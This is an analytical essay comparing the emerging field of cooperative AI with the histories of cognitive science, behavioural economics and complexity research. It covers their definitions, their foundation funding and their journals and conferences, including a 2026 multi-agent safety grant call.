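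The article did not produce agreement on how broad the field's question should be, even among researchers who already shared a subject, a tool and much of their mathematics. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, praised the article but replied that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe. *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007) agreed with much of it but concluded that the field's central concerns were narrow compared with the variety of its work.

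The same uncertainty affects cooperative AI today. In the earlier example of two companies whose agents share a computing service, suppose an agent now earns 7 instead of 5 when it grabs and the other restrains itself.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Could one gain without the other losing? | Agents showing restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 6 | No | 2 |
| One grabs | 7, 0 | 7 | No | 1 |
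| Both grab | 1, 1 | 2 | Yes | 0 |

The best outcome is for one agent to grab if researchers measure total value, and for both to restrain themselves if they count the agents that cooperate. Both outcomes are equally free of conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, although one company gets nothing in the second. Researchers use all of these standards. They agree that it is bad if both agents grab, but they could run the same experiment and disagree about which treatment worked best.

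### A model that two fields might share

In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) try to join complexity research to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. They find that complexity researchers want to understand cooperation before improving it, while multi-agent learning researchers want to improve it first. Complexity researchers build simple models in which "cooperate" is one of the available actions, and typically measure how many agents choose it. In multi-agent learning, agents must discover for themselves what cooperating involves in a complicated environment, and researchers usually measure total welfare. The simple models take little compute and are easy to explain, but they leave out most of what real agents do. Large simulations include more of it but take a lot of compute and are hard to interpret.

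Barfuss and colleagues propose a common model that describes learning as gradual change in an agent's probabilities. For an agent that either restrains itself or grabs, a simplified version is:

*p*′ = *p*e^*a* / (*p*e^*a* + (1 − *p*)e^*b*)

Here *p* is the present probability of restraint and *p*′ is the next one. The number *a* measures how far the results of restraint have been above or below expectations, multiplied by the speed of learning, and *b* is the same quantity for grabbing. If *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is −0.4, the probability of restraint rises to 0.69. Biologists use closely related equations for evolution, where *p* is the share of a population with some trait. A biologist and a computer scientist can therefore study the same equation, one as natural selection and the other as learning.

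Their example has two agents sharing an environment that may collapse. Each agent gains by exploiting the other, but exploitation makes a collapse more likely, and after a collapse both suffer until the environment recovers. Whether they cooperate depends on the discount factor, the weight they give each reward relative to the one before it. Below 0.7, the agents always end up exploiting each other, and above 0.85 they always cooperate. Between those values, the outcome depends on how cooperative they were at the start.

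In that middle range, the agents' behavior depends on their history. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor while the agents were learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7. Learning also took roughly ten times as long around 0.75 as at high values. An engineer who saw steady behavior for a long time could wrongly conclude that the agents had finished learning. Complexity researchers have seen such patterns in lakes and climates, and have developed warning signs for them that multi-agent researchers could try.

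This is the most promising candidate for a common model in cooperative AI, because it produces numbers that researchers in two fields can check. But it is very simple. The example has two agents and an environment with only two states, and Barfuss and colleagues say it is still an open question when large systems behave this way. Many agents built on language models also do not change their underlying model while they work, so the equations may describe the training of such agents better than their behavior in use.

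### Which field does cooperative AI resemble?

Like behavioural economics, cooperative AI uses payoff tables and has an assumption to challenge, which is that agents that are safe alone will be safe together. Experimenters can test this by comparing groups with single agents, as two of the 2026 studies did. But expected utility, which behavioural economists challenged, was a theory that economists taught and defended. Few safety researchers would defend the claim that testing agents separately is enough, even if many of them test that way. Showing them that the claim is false may change how they test, but there is no established theory for the new results to amend.

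The resemblance to cognitive science is in the premises, which could divide researchers. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' basic preferences as given, and the distinction between common and conflicting interests depends on those preferences being fairly stable. A language-model agent may choose differently when somebody rewords its instructions. If its preferences are that unstable, some researchers may prefer to describe it as following roles or social norms, which would require a different kind of model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could have goals that differ from its members' goals. This could also divide researchers, because it would be unclear whose welfare a cooperative system should improve.

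Cooperative AI currently most resembles complexity research. Cooperative AI researchers share simulations and a label but have several definitions, and their subject has grown from cooperation between agents to include network failures, cyberattacks and the government of whole artificial economies. This breadth helps attract people from many disciplines, as it did in Santa Fe. The main difference is that cooperative AI has a narrower central question, and the Santa Fe founders had nothing comparable in 1984. The question is about agents whose goals partly conflict, and researchers can already express it in numbers.

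The field's future may therefore depend on whether its researchers agree on a measure. One candidate is the share of the best achievable total that the agents obtain, which Paliskara and colleagues used for their computing task, perhaps reported alongside how evenly the agents divided it. If most experiments on agents with conflicting goals report a common measure by the end of 2028, economists and political scientists should start using the results in their own models. If the measures remain as varied as they are now, cooperative AI will probably keep its name and its simulations, but its findings will seldom be useful outside the discipline that produced them. To test this, one could record the measures used in 100 experimental papers from 2028 that cite the 2020 agenda or the 2025 report, then check over the next two years how often researchers from other disciplines use the numbers rather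 than just mention the papers. The prediction would be wrong if those researchers used results on unusual measures just as often as results on common ones.

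## Money: what founding grants bought

Most academic grants come from competitions in which specialists judge one another's proposals, and proposals that combine distant disciplines tend to do worse. All three of the older fields relied heavily on private foundations or donors in their early years. The sums varied a great deal. Behavioural economics seems to have cost its funders the least, though it changed its parent discipline the most.

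### Interdisciplinary proposals in open competitions

The best evidence on how interdisciplinary proposals fare comes from Australia. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) studied all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme covers every academic subject in a single annual competition, and the council released data on both rejected and funded proposals.

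Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and give each one a percentage weight. The council arranges these fields in a tree, so that genetics is close to biochemistry and far from sculpture. Bromham and colleagues used the weights and the tree to score each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mixture of very distant fields. Like Rao–Stirling diversity, the score depends on both balance and distance. Their fitted equation for the chance of success was

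chance = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

This gives a success rate of 20.5% for a score of 0 and 14.7% for a score of 1. A researcher with highly interdisciplinary ideas would need about seven proposals, on average, to win one grant, and a specialist about five. The pattern held in nearly all research fields and after Bromham and colleagues accounted for the number of investigators and the type of university. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so teamwork does not explain the lower success rate.

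Reviewers may be the reason interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argued that specialists may be ill-equipped to judge how a project will integrate its parts. The proposals could also be weaker on average, because people from different disciplines need time to develop a common language before they can plan good research. Bromham and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not distinguish between the two explanations.

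The Australian Research Council responded by letting applicants label their proposals as interdisciplinary and by recruiting assessors with experience of such work. *Interdisciplinary projects* (2017), the council's reply to a senator, reported that labelled proposals had an 18.5% success rate that year, compared with 18.7% for all proposals. But the label was broad enough that 59% of funded projects carried it. A zoologist working with a botanist could claim it, although Bromham's score for their proposal would be low, so the most distant combinations of fields may still have been at a disadvantage.

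A foundation can avoid this problem by choosing a field first and then looking for people to work in it.

### Sloan and cognitive science

The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation whose president was a psychologist, funded cognitive science from early on. When George Miller and Jerome Bruner proposed a Harvard institute to study the nature of knowledge, the dean, McGeorge Bundy, is said to have asked what else Harvard did, but Carnegie paid for the institute. The psychologist Howard Gardner tells this story in a history of the field that appeared in Spanish (Gardner, 1987, *Las primeras décadas de la ciencia cognitiva*).

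Much larger sums came from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Sloan ran "particular programs", each of which spent heavily on one area for a few years in the hope of a breakthrough. It had just done this for neuroscience and wanted another subject. In 1976 its officials invited leading researchers to give their views on cognitive science, and nearly all of them attended. The officials recognised that the field was less mature than neuroscience had been, but still decided to spend up to $15 million over five to seven years, which later rose to $20 million. Sloan began with small grants to many institutions and then made large ones to a few universities. Sloan also supported Gardner's own book, so he was not writing as an outsider.

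Sloan's officials also influenced the field's name and scope. Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, recalled that researchers at Harvard spoke of "cognitive studies" and those at Carnegie Mellon of "information-processing psychology". The difference hardly mattered until two Sloan vice-presidents needed a name for research linking the brain to the mind, and picked "cognitive science". In 1977 Miller heard that a Sloan staff member might recommend funding only artificial intelligence. He argued, "shamelessly" in his own word, that the money would then be spent on computers, and that at least six disciplines were involved. Sloan's officials welcomed a case for spreading the money more widely, because people had been complaining that Sloan had become part of the endowment of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a centre of AI research.

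The hexagon's six disciplines were therefore partly the result of a successful funding pitch. Miller thought only psychology, linguistics and computer science were central. The wider list brought in more supporters but committed the field to uniting disciplines that shared no single problem.

The 1978 committee that drew the hexagon met once, in Kansas City, where experts in one discipline soon became unwilling to judge another. Each wrote a summary of his own subject, and Miller and two other editors "patched together" a report. Sloan accepted it and went ahead with the programme. According to Gardner, most readers thought the report undervalued their own work, and other researchers objected so fiercely that it was never published.

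Sloan required universities to spend the money on promoting communication between disciplines, and seminars and symposia flourished for several years. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993) credits the large grants with establishing research centres at several universities, and adds that Sloan paid for three conferences on teaching. Sloan also helped pay for the Cognitive Science Society's 1981 conference in Berkeley (Cognitive Science Society, 1981) and the editorial costs of a new journal (Behavioral and Brain Sciences, 1979).

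It is harder to tell which lasting institutions owed their existence to Sloan. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD) had a Sloan grant from 1979 to 1984 that brought together researchers from subjects as far apart as linguistics and engineering. In a later fundraising proposal, UCSD credited those discussions with leading to the world's first department of cognitive science. But UCSD's *Department History* describes the 1986 decision to create the department as the outcome of a decade of joint courses, research and conferences, and does not mention Sloan. Fundraisers have a reason to emphasise what earlier donations achieved. The grant probably helped a group that was already active.

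Cognitive science as a whole was also under way before Sloan's main grants, and the money sped it up. The field's journal published its first issue in January 1977, before those grants. The money also encouraged researchers to relabel themselves, and Gardner reports that they joked about waking up one day to discover they had been cognitive scientists all their lives.

By 1993 more than 40 American colleges and universities had undergraduate programmes in cognitive science, but few had departments. Most programmes borrowed courses and teachers from older departments and often had to renegotiate the arrangement. Stillings and the other participants in a national workshop concluded that a new round of funding was needed. Miller regretted that Sloan did not follow up its programme, and noted that some veterans doubted whether it had succeeded.

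### A second attempt, with two disciplines

One of Sloan's smaller grants may have had the clearest result. It went to Michael Gazzaniga, who studied patients with brain damage at Cornell's medical school. Miller credits the grant with enabling Gazzaniga to start cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain carries out mental processes.

Another foundation, the James S. McDonnell Foundation, developed the idea after John Bruer became its president in 1986 and asked Miller to help organise a programme. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering George A. Miller*, Bruer describes how the planners began with a summer school and five panels, on subjects such as memory and attention. The panels were meant to get neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists talking and to outline research that the foundation might support. The planners spent 18 months on this before they had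 grant guidelines, and by then the Pew Charitable Trusts had agreed to share the cost. Miller directed the McDonnell–Pew programme from 1989 to 1994, according to Princeton University's *George Miller, Princeton psychology professor and cognitive pioneer, dies* (2012).

The two foundations set aside $12 million for the first three years. Pennisi reported in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that more than a dozen universities and research groups competed for six grants of $1.2 million each. One grant went to a joint centre in La Jolla, which was meant to let students at three institutions work with senior researchers at all three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*. The six grants came to $7.2 million, leaving $4.8 million for everything else. Dupont wrote in *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* that a main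 aim of the programme was to support outstanding postdoctoral work that other funders were likely to neglect.

Bruer thought the programme played a significant role in advancing the subject, though his own foundation had paid for it. Its advantages over Sloan's were that it joined two disciplines instead of six and that their members had worked out what they wanted to study before the main grants began. It was also well timed, because new scanners were letting researchers see which parts of a healthy person's brain became active during a task. Cognitive neuroscience would probably have grown without the $12 million, though perhaps more slowly.

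### Economists who were willing to be influenced

Eric Wanner, a psychologist by training, edited Harvard University Press's cognitive science series in the 1970s. Kahneman and Tversky were on its advisory board, so he heard about prospect theory early. In 1982 he moved to the Sloan Foundation, where he hoped to bring psychologists and economists together. At a cognitive science conference in Rochester, New York, he asked Kahneman and Tversky how a foundation could help.

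Kahneman answered, in remarks the Russell Sage Foundation has reprinted, that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on such a project. He advised Wanner to back "economists who were willing to be influenced" rather than pay psychologists to try to change economics.

The advice makes sense because economists mostly listen to, and hire, other economists. A psychologist with a grant could have produced more evidence that people make mistakes, but would still have been an outsider asking economists to care. An economist could have put the same findings into an economic model, sent a paper on it to an economics journal and taught it to economics students.

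The first grant paid for Richard Thaler to spend 1983–84 with Kahneman in Vancouver. Accounts differ on who provided it. The journalist Evan Goldstein wrote in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that it was Sloan's first grant in the area. Kahneman attributed it to Russell Sage in 2008 and again in a later film, quoted in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler on the Beginning of Behavioral Economics*.

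Judging by the dates, the money almost certainly came from Sloan. AAPSS's *About Eric Wanner* says that Wanner started the behavioural economics initiative while at Sloan and became president of Russell Sage only in 1986. The Russell Sage Foundation dates its programme, launched jointly with Sloan, to the same year. Kahneman probably remembered Wanner's role in arranging the money correctly but linked the money to Russell Sage, which Wanner led for much longer.

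The Russell Sage Foundation spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics between 1986 and about 2011, including a summer school for young economists but excluding Sloan's spending. Wanner said, "These are not princely sums." Some grants were tiny. After a 2008 meeting about using behavioural economics in regulation, the foundation gave $26,055 towards a steering committee that included Thaler (*Behavioral Economics and Federal Government Policy*). Colin Camerer, himself a behavioural economist, called the programme the best investment in social science that any foundation had ever made.

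The $8.3 million could achieve so much partly because universities paid for nearly everything else. A foundation paid for one year of Thaler's time, and economics departments and business schools paid for the decades in which he used what he learned that year. The full cost of behavioural economics, including professors' salaries and other research grants, was far higher.

Kahneman's advice also may not generalize. He described it after it had worked, and funders who followed similar advice and failed are less likely to tell the story. Thaler needed little persuading, since he had applied prospect theory to consumers three years before the grant. And the advice assumes that the new field has one discipline to convince. To follow it in cognitive science, Sloan would first have had to decide which of six disciplines it most wanted to change.

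### The Santa Fe Institute: large plans and a small budget

The founders of the Santa Fe Institute hoped for far more money than any of these programmes provided. A 1984 document set a target of $230 million (Li Vigni, 2025, *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*), though another account gives the goal as up to $100 million. The 1984 document allotted $80 million to forty professorships, $60 million to a hundred other scientists, $20 million to laboratories, offices and classrooms, and the rest to other costs.

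The institute's budget was about $100,000 in its first year, passed $1 million by 1988, and settled at about $12 million a year in the early 2000s. Its funders included the MacArthur Foundation and federal agencies, which gave grants; Citibank, which paid for research on financial markets; and George Cowan, who provided money to buy the house that became the institute's permanent home in 1994.

This shortage of money affected the research. The founders had wanted experiments as well as theory, and Murray Gell-Mann ruled out only very expensive kinds, such as particle physics and astronomy. But even modest laboratories cost more than the founders could raise. Computers were much cheaper. In 2013 the institute replaced its whole computing cluster for $50,000. At that price, the $20 million in the original plan would have bought 400 such clusters, or more after adjusting for inflation.

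The small budget also explains the institute's residential site. After neighbours objected, the city banned laboratories and student dormitories there. In 1993 the institute's vice-president assured officials that researchers experimented only "on whiteboards and computers".

Li Vigni argues that the budget and the site help explain why complexity researchers came to rely on computer models. They convincingly explain why the institute has no laboratories, but are a weaker explanation of why its researchers took up computing, since several founders had worked with computers at Los Alamos for decades and discussed supercomputers at their first meetings. Li Vigni accepts this, and considers the habits of physicists the main cause. The neighbours' objections probably mattered least, because laboratories already cost far more than the founders could raise, as Daniel Stein, a physicist who joined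 the institute early on, told Li Vigni. With $230 million, they would probably have had both laboratories and computers.

The institute had no laboratories, so anyone with a few offices, some computers and money for visitors could open a similar centre, even when budgets were tight. This helps explain how complexity institutes spread to some sixty places. But most of these institutes could test their models only with other people's data. After Horgan's criticism in 1995, Santa Fe's leaders tried to compensate by giving preference to junior researchers who planned to do experiments or collect data elsewhere.

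Donors can influence which questions researchers ask as well as which tools they use. Citibank's money at the Santa Fe Institute funded research on markets, not on ant colonies or immune systems. Li Vigni goes further, arguing in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* that the institute promoted a capitalist and Darwinian view of the economy and that its approach to fundraising "tends to commodify science". But Citibank was paying for an alternative to standard economics, so its money also supported researchers who disagreed with most economists.

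### Who pays for cooperative AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation started with a $15 million commitment and makes fairly small grants. In July 2025 it listed five recent ones, worth about $570,000 in total (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

| Recipient | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | $213,707 | AI support for humanitarian negotiators |
| New York University | $150,974 | Agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners |
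| Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit | £74,344 | How agents acquire goals such as spite |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 Swedish kronor | Measuring how well AI systems can coerce others |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 Swedish kronor | Risks to international security from interacting agents |

The Uppsala grant is the closest to what Kahneman recommended. It went to Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research, so she already has a university post in one of the disciplines that people in the field want to reach. It was also the foundation's first grant on its early-career track.

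A larger source of money appeared in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of agents. Google DeepMind's partners are the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. ARIA is a British government agency whose own programme on networks of agents, Scaling Trust, aims to let agents make secure contracts with each other without an intermediary.

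Under the terms of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious work, and had to finish within one or two years. The whole sum would pay for ten awards of $1 million or 33 exploratory awards of $300,000. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to choose the recipients in the autumn.

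Companies may take part in a project but not lead it, and nobody may use the money for lobbying or for research designed to advocate particular policies. The funders also ask whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, Schmidt Sciences, which runs the competition, limits overheads to 10%, so universities would have to cover any further building and administrative costs themselves.

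Schmidt Sciences normally funds projects one year at a time, with no guarantee of renewal. This lets it stop projects that are going badly, but it also makes hiring harder, because few good researchers want to move for a job that may last only a year. Schmidt Sciences will fund several years at once if a university cannot legally hire people otherwise.

### The sums in today's money

The table converts the sums using the American consumer price index. The figure for Sloan assumes that it spent most of the money around 1980 or 1981. Prices rose so fast in those years that the true figure could be between about $60 million and $105 million.

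| Funding | Sum at the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sloan, cognitive science, from the late 1970s | $20 million | about $75 million |
| McDonnell–Pew, first three years, from about 1990 | $12 million | about $30 million |
| Russell Sage, behavioural economics, 1986 to about 2011 | $8.3 million | about $17 million |
| Santa Fe Institute, a single year's budget, early 2000s | $12 million | about $21 million |
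| Cooperative AI Foundation, initial commitment, 2021 | $15 million | about $18 million |
| Joint call for multi-agent safety, 2026 | up to $10 million | about $10 million |

In 2025 dollars, the Santa Fe Institute spent more in one year than Russell Sage spent on behavioural economics in a quarter of a century. The institute had to pay for its own staff, building and visitors, while Russell Sage added small sums to careers that universities were already funding, so the difference is not evidence of waste. Three fields are also too few to show that larger grants caused worse results, especially since Sloan took on the harder task of connecting six disciplines.

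Cooperative AI is not short of money by historical standards. The initial commitment and the 2026 call together come to about $28 million, roughly what McDonnell and Pew spent at the start of cognitive neuroscience and more than Russell Sage spent on behavioural economics. However, consumer prices are a poor guide to what researchers can buy. Thaler could do much of his early work with a pencil and some questionnaires, whereas researchers who test teams of advanced AI agents may have to spend much of a grant on computing.

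### When AI companies are among the funders

Sloan had no financial interest in whether the mind is a computer, but Google sells AI models and will probably sell many of the agents whose failures researchers are meant to study with the new grants.

Supporters of such funding can reasonably say that the companies creating a risk should help pay for research on it. These companies also know how people use their agents, which outsiders seldom do. Google DeepMind argues that no laboratory can solve the problem alone, and that a diverse group of independent researchers will make safety standards more transparent and robust. The terms of the call give this argument some support, since universities and nonprofits lead the projects and normally keep the rights to their inventions, and Google is sharing the decisions with a public agency and two philanthropies. If companies paid only for research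 by their own staff, outsiders would have less chance to find mistakes.

Critics can point to how the funders chose the questions. The funders say three documents inspired the call: a paper from Google DeepMind, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA's plan for Scaling Trust. All three came from organisations behind the call, and the first criterion for judging a proposal is how well it fits the resulting agenda. That agenda is about how to make huge numbers of agents safe together, on the assumption that companies will deploy them. A proposal to study whether companies should connect so many agents at all would probably fit less well.

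Yearly payments could also make recipients cautious. If a team found an embarrassing weakness in Google's Gemini models six months into a two-year project, it would then have to ask a group that includes Google for its second year of money. The team's members could take this into account without anyone threatening them. Individual funders may also attach their own conditions to the awards they pay for.

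The ban on policy advocacy is weaker evidence of a company's influence, because US law limits lobbying by charities regardless of their partners. The other funders' independence is also questionable, since Schmidt Sciences' money comes largely from Google's success.

The history of the three fields suggests that the choice of questions is the greater concern. Miller's appeal to Sloan changed the scope of cognitive science, and Citibank's money drew complexity researchers towards markets, but neither case involved falsified results. Funders with no connection to AI companies could provide a good safeguard by supporting the questions that the joint call leaves out. Researchers could also check for bias by comparing papers funded by the call with other papers that test the same models. If the funded papers consistently found fewer failures than the other papers did in Google's models, but not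 in its competitors', the critics would have strong evidence.

### After the grants end

Sloan's grants for cognitive science lasted only a few years, and few universities created departments to continue the work the grants had funded. The economists whom Sloan and Russell Sage supported could continue their work because universities kept paying them. The 2026 awards will last two years at most, so by about 2029 whether their recipients can continue will also depend on whether universities pay them.

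If the grants end and no other funder replaces them, recipients with secure university posts will probably keep publishing on interactions between agents, while most teams whose salaries depend on the grants will probably move to other subjects. To test this, one could record who pays each project leader's salary at the time of the award, then count the leader's papers on agents with different principals in the two years after the grant ends. The prediction would be wrong if leaders who had depended on grants published as many of these papers, on average, as those with secure posts.

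Kahneman's advice also implies that economists, lawyers and political scientists who receive awards will publish at least some of their results in their own disciplines' journals, while computer scientists will rarely publish in those journals, even when they study markets or treaties. If computer scientists published there just as often, the funders' choice of discipline would matter much less.

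## Meetings, journals and acceptance by established disciplines

Researchers in a new field can start their own meetings and journals, whose referees will understand their work, or compete for space in those of a parent discipline, whose readers may not want it. The choice affects careers as well as ideas, because hiring committees in economics, for example, give most credit to papers in journals that economists read. Cognitive scientists and complexity researchers mostly built their own venues, while the behavioural economists who changed economics mostly used economists' venues, where they got a rough reception at first.

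### Cognitive science: a society and two journals

Cognitive science began at a symposium that a professional group of engineers interested in information theory held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1956. The group's journal printed the papers by Chomsky, Miller, and Newell and Simon. For the next twenty years, people in the field published mostly in the journals of their home disciplines. After the journal *Cognitive Science* started in 1977 and the society's meetings in 1979, psychologists could present computer models without first persuading a referee that programming was part of psychology. Connectionists such as Jeffrey Elman could also publish in the journal.

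Anyone can submit a paper to the journal, but as Bender points out, its editors can choose only from what they receive. They give priority to papers written for readers in several disciplines and tend to return narrowly specialised ones without sending them to referees, but they can't accept papers that anthropologists don't submit. Most anthropologists also can't manage the dates or cost of the society's conference. An open venue therefore tends to reflect the size of each discipline and how easily its members can take part.

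The society started *Topics in Cognitive Science* in 2009 partly to correct this. Each group of articles on a topic has to represent several points of view, and the editorial board looks for contributors who don't consider themselves cognitive scientists.

Bender compared 442 of these topic articles with 53 papers that the journal had reprinted as the best from two conferences. Culture and embodiment were among the ten most common subjects in the titles and keywords of the topic articles, but neither appeared in the conference papers. With so few conference papers, one subject could be missing by chance. A subject that came up in 5% of all papers would be absent from a sample of 53 about 7% of the time. But anthropology and quantum theory were missing too, so the board's recruiting probably widened the range of subjects. The society had been meeting for thirty years before it had a journal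 whose board recruited authors.

### Complexity research: long workshops and an unpopular journal

The Santa Fe Institute's most useful invention may have been a meeting it called an "integrative workshop", in which two or three dozen people spent one or two weeks together. Each person gave a talk, and then the group proposed connections between the talks. In two weeks, each of 30 participants could spend an hour alone with every other and still have most of the time left, which nobody could do at a conference of a thousand. Li Vigni gives the example of a network of ecologists, mathematicians and physicists from four parts of the world who meet regularly at such workshops and write joint papers on general theories of ecosystems.

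The institute's members had less success with a journal, *Complexity*, which some of them launched with a commercial publisher in the 1990s. Several researchers told Li Vigni that they preferred to publish in specialist journals with higher impact factors (more citations per paper on average). This made sense for each author, since a biologist's colleagues would notice a good result in a biology journal but might never see it in *Complexity*. But when enough authors made the same choice, the new journal was left with weaker papers, which gave other authors even more reason to avoid it, a small social dilemma that many new journals face.

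European complexity researchers built a scientific society, which the Santa Fe Institute had never tried to do. In 2004 a small group, mostly physicists and engineers, organised the first European Conference on Complex Systems in Turin with support from two European Commission officials. The society grew out of that meeting, and the conference became a regular series. An Italian physicist told Li Vigni that the conferences were useful for visibility, discussion and lobbying, and gave the group a public identity. The lobbying seems to have worked, since the Commission became the field's main European funder over the next decade.

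A public identity also had drawbacks. An official in Brussels recalled applicants who said they had ideas from complexity science when they didn't. The official also said some genuine complexity researchers avoided mentioning the field in the disciplines they had moved into, for fear of giving offence. The conferences made it easier to win grants for complexity research, but they did little to persuade geographers or public health specialists, most of whom did not attend.

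### Behavioural economics: an argument with economists

The best-known early test of behavioural economics was "The Behavioral Foundations of Economic Theory", a conference at the University of Chicago. The psychologist Robin Hogarth and the economist Melvin Reder organised it and invited people from both sides. The historian Floris Heukelom, quoted by the Russell Sage Foundation, dates it to June 1986. Eric Wanner, who had funded much of the behavioural work, remembered 1985, and he may well be right, since the *Journal of Business* published the papers in October 1986.

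Wanner recalled that the finance economists "were out to kill them" and that some wrote papers simply to ridicule behavioural finance, the study of how investors' psychology affects markets. He named Merton Miller, a Chicago professor who later shared a Nobel prize. Wanner was hardly neutral, and the argument in Miller's published paper is more serious than Wanner's description suggests.

Miller's subject was dividends. Suppose an investor owns 100 shares worth $50 each and wants $200 in cash. If the company pays a dividend of $2 a share, she gets her $200 and each share falls to about $48, leaving her with about $4,800 in shares. If it pays nothing, she can sell four shares for $200 and keep 96, also worth $4,800. At the time, the American government taxed most people's dividends more heavily than their gains from selling shares, so she should have preferred to sell. Yet companies paid dividends,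 and shareholders liked them. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman had suggested in 1984 that investors control their spending by following a rule that they may spend dividends but never capital.

Miller agreed that real shareholders have stories like this, about family quarrels, legacies and divorces as well as self-control. He argued that economists should leave such stories out because they are too interesting and distract from the forces that set prices across the market. This is a reasonable objection to a theory based on individual behaviour. To answer it, behavioural economists had to find evidence that psychology affects prices and present it to people like Miller.

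In a 1985 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler reasoned that if investors overreact to news, shares that have done very badly should be too cheap. They formed groups of the 35 worst and 35 best performers over three years and followed them for the next three. The past losers did better than the past winners by about 25 percentage points. Critics replied that shares in struggling companies are riskier and so ought to earn more. Economists never fully settled the dispute, but both sides used the same data and published in the same journals, and nobody had to accept psychology as a subject to take part.

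Thaler reached a wider audience in 1987, when the American Economic Association began sending its members a new journal, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which carried his "Anomalies" column. The first instalment was about the January effect. In one long series of American data, shares returned about 3.5% on average in January and about 0.5% in other months. Thaler and Imas later left this kind of seasonal pattern out of their book, so the column's success did not depend on every anomaly lasting. The column worked because thousands of economists with no interest in psychology received it by post and could read an instalment in a few minutes.

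From 1991 Thaler and the economist Robert Shiller also ran regular meetings on behavioural finance at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation whose working papers most American economists follow. Speakers had to answer finance specialists' questions about risk and data before they tried to publish. In 1994 Shiller began a similar series on macroeconomics with George Akerlof. The host and format were much the same, but behavioural ideas made far less progress among macroeconomists, so access to the parent discipline's meetings was not enough to win acceptance. One likely reason is that finance researchers have daily prices for thousands of shares and can test a surprising claim quickly, while macroeconomists may wait years for another recession.

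Behavioural economists also had their own venues. The *Journal of Behavioral Economics* started in 1972, the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in 1981 and a society in 1982. These were open to researchers closer to George Katona and Herbert Simon, who did not want to keep most of standard theory. They were useful to their members, but the papers that changed economists' minds appeared mainly in economics journals. Of the three histories, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because researchers in the same field used both kinds of venue at the same time. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups also had different ideas, and a paper that rejects all of standard theory is harder to publish in an economics journal.

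Publishing in economists' journals also had drawbacks. Authors had to present their findings as departures from a theory they thought was wrong. Questions that did not fit this form, such as Simon's, got less attention, even though he attended the Chicago conference.

### Fields that ask to be let in

Donald Hambrick and Ming-Jer Chen gave a general account of this process in *New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements* (2008). They thought that members of most new fields seek acceptance from established professors rather than rebel against them, because those professors control the posts and journals that the newcomers want. Frickel and Gross, by contrast, had emphasised resistance and conflict. In Hambrick and Chen's account, the members of an aspiring field must do three things. They must differentiate the field by showing that it deals with important problems that existing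 fields neglect, mobilise people and resources through meetings, networks and journals, and build legitimacy by convincing established scholars that the work meets their standards.

Strategic management, the study of why some companies do better than others, grew out of a business school course, usually called business policy, that professors taught by discussing individual companies. Its supporters held a planning conference in Pittsburgh in 1977, started the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1980 and founded a society soon afterwards. They also replaced many of the case discussions with statistics and with theories from economics and sociology, which their colleagues respected more, and ran their own venues by the standards of these neighbouring disciplines.

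The evidence for the theory is mainly this one success, and Hambrick and Chen both belonged to the field they studied. One success can show how the three steps fit together, but not whether failed fields took the same steps. The field also had an advantage few others share, which is that many business schools required the course and so needed somebody to teach it, whatever economists thought of the research.

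The three older fields make a better test, because their outcomes differed.

| | Differentiation | Mobilisation | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive science** | The mind as a processor of information, which no single discipline could explain | A society, a conference and two journals | Well-known founders, and experimental methods from psychology |
| **Behavioural economics** | Predictable errors that standard theory ruled out | Small meetings, many of them with economists | Economists' formulas and data, in economists' journals |
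| **Complexity research** | Systems that researchers could not understand from their parts | Workshops, institutes and a European society | Nobel prizewinners, mathematics from physics, and popular books |

All three fields did something under each heading, so the steps alone can't explain why only one became a normal part of a large discipline. The difference seems to be whose approval their members won. According to Li Vigni, George Cowan, the Santa Fe Institute's first president, said that its list of Nobel winners and National Academy members made complexity "look more respectable". That was no doubt true for donors and journalists, but most of the people on the list were physicists, and a young ecologist or geographer needed the approval of ecologists or geographers. Behavioural economists, by contrast, sought approval from the people who would later decide whether to hire their students.

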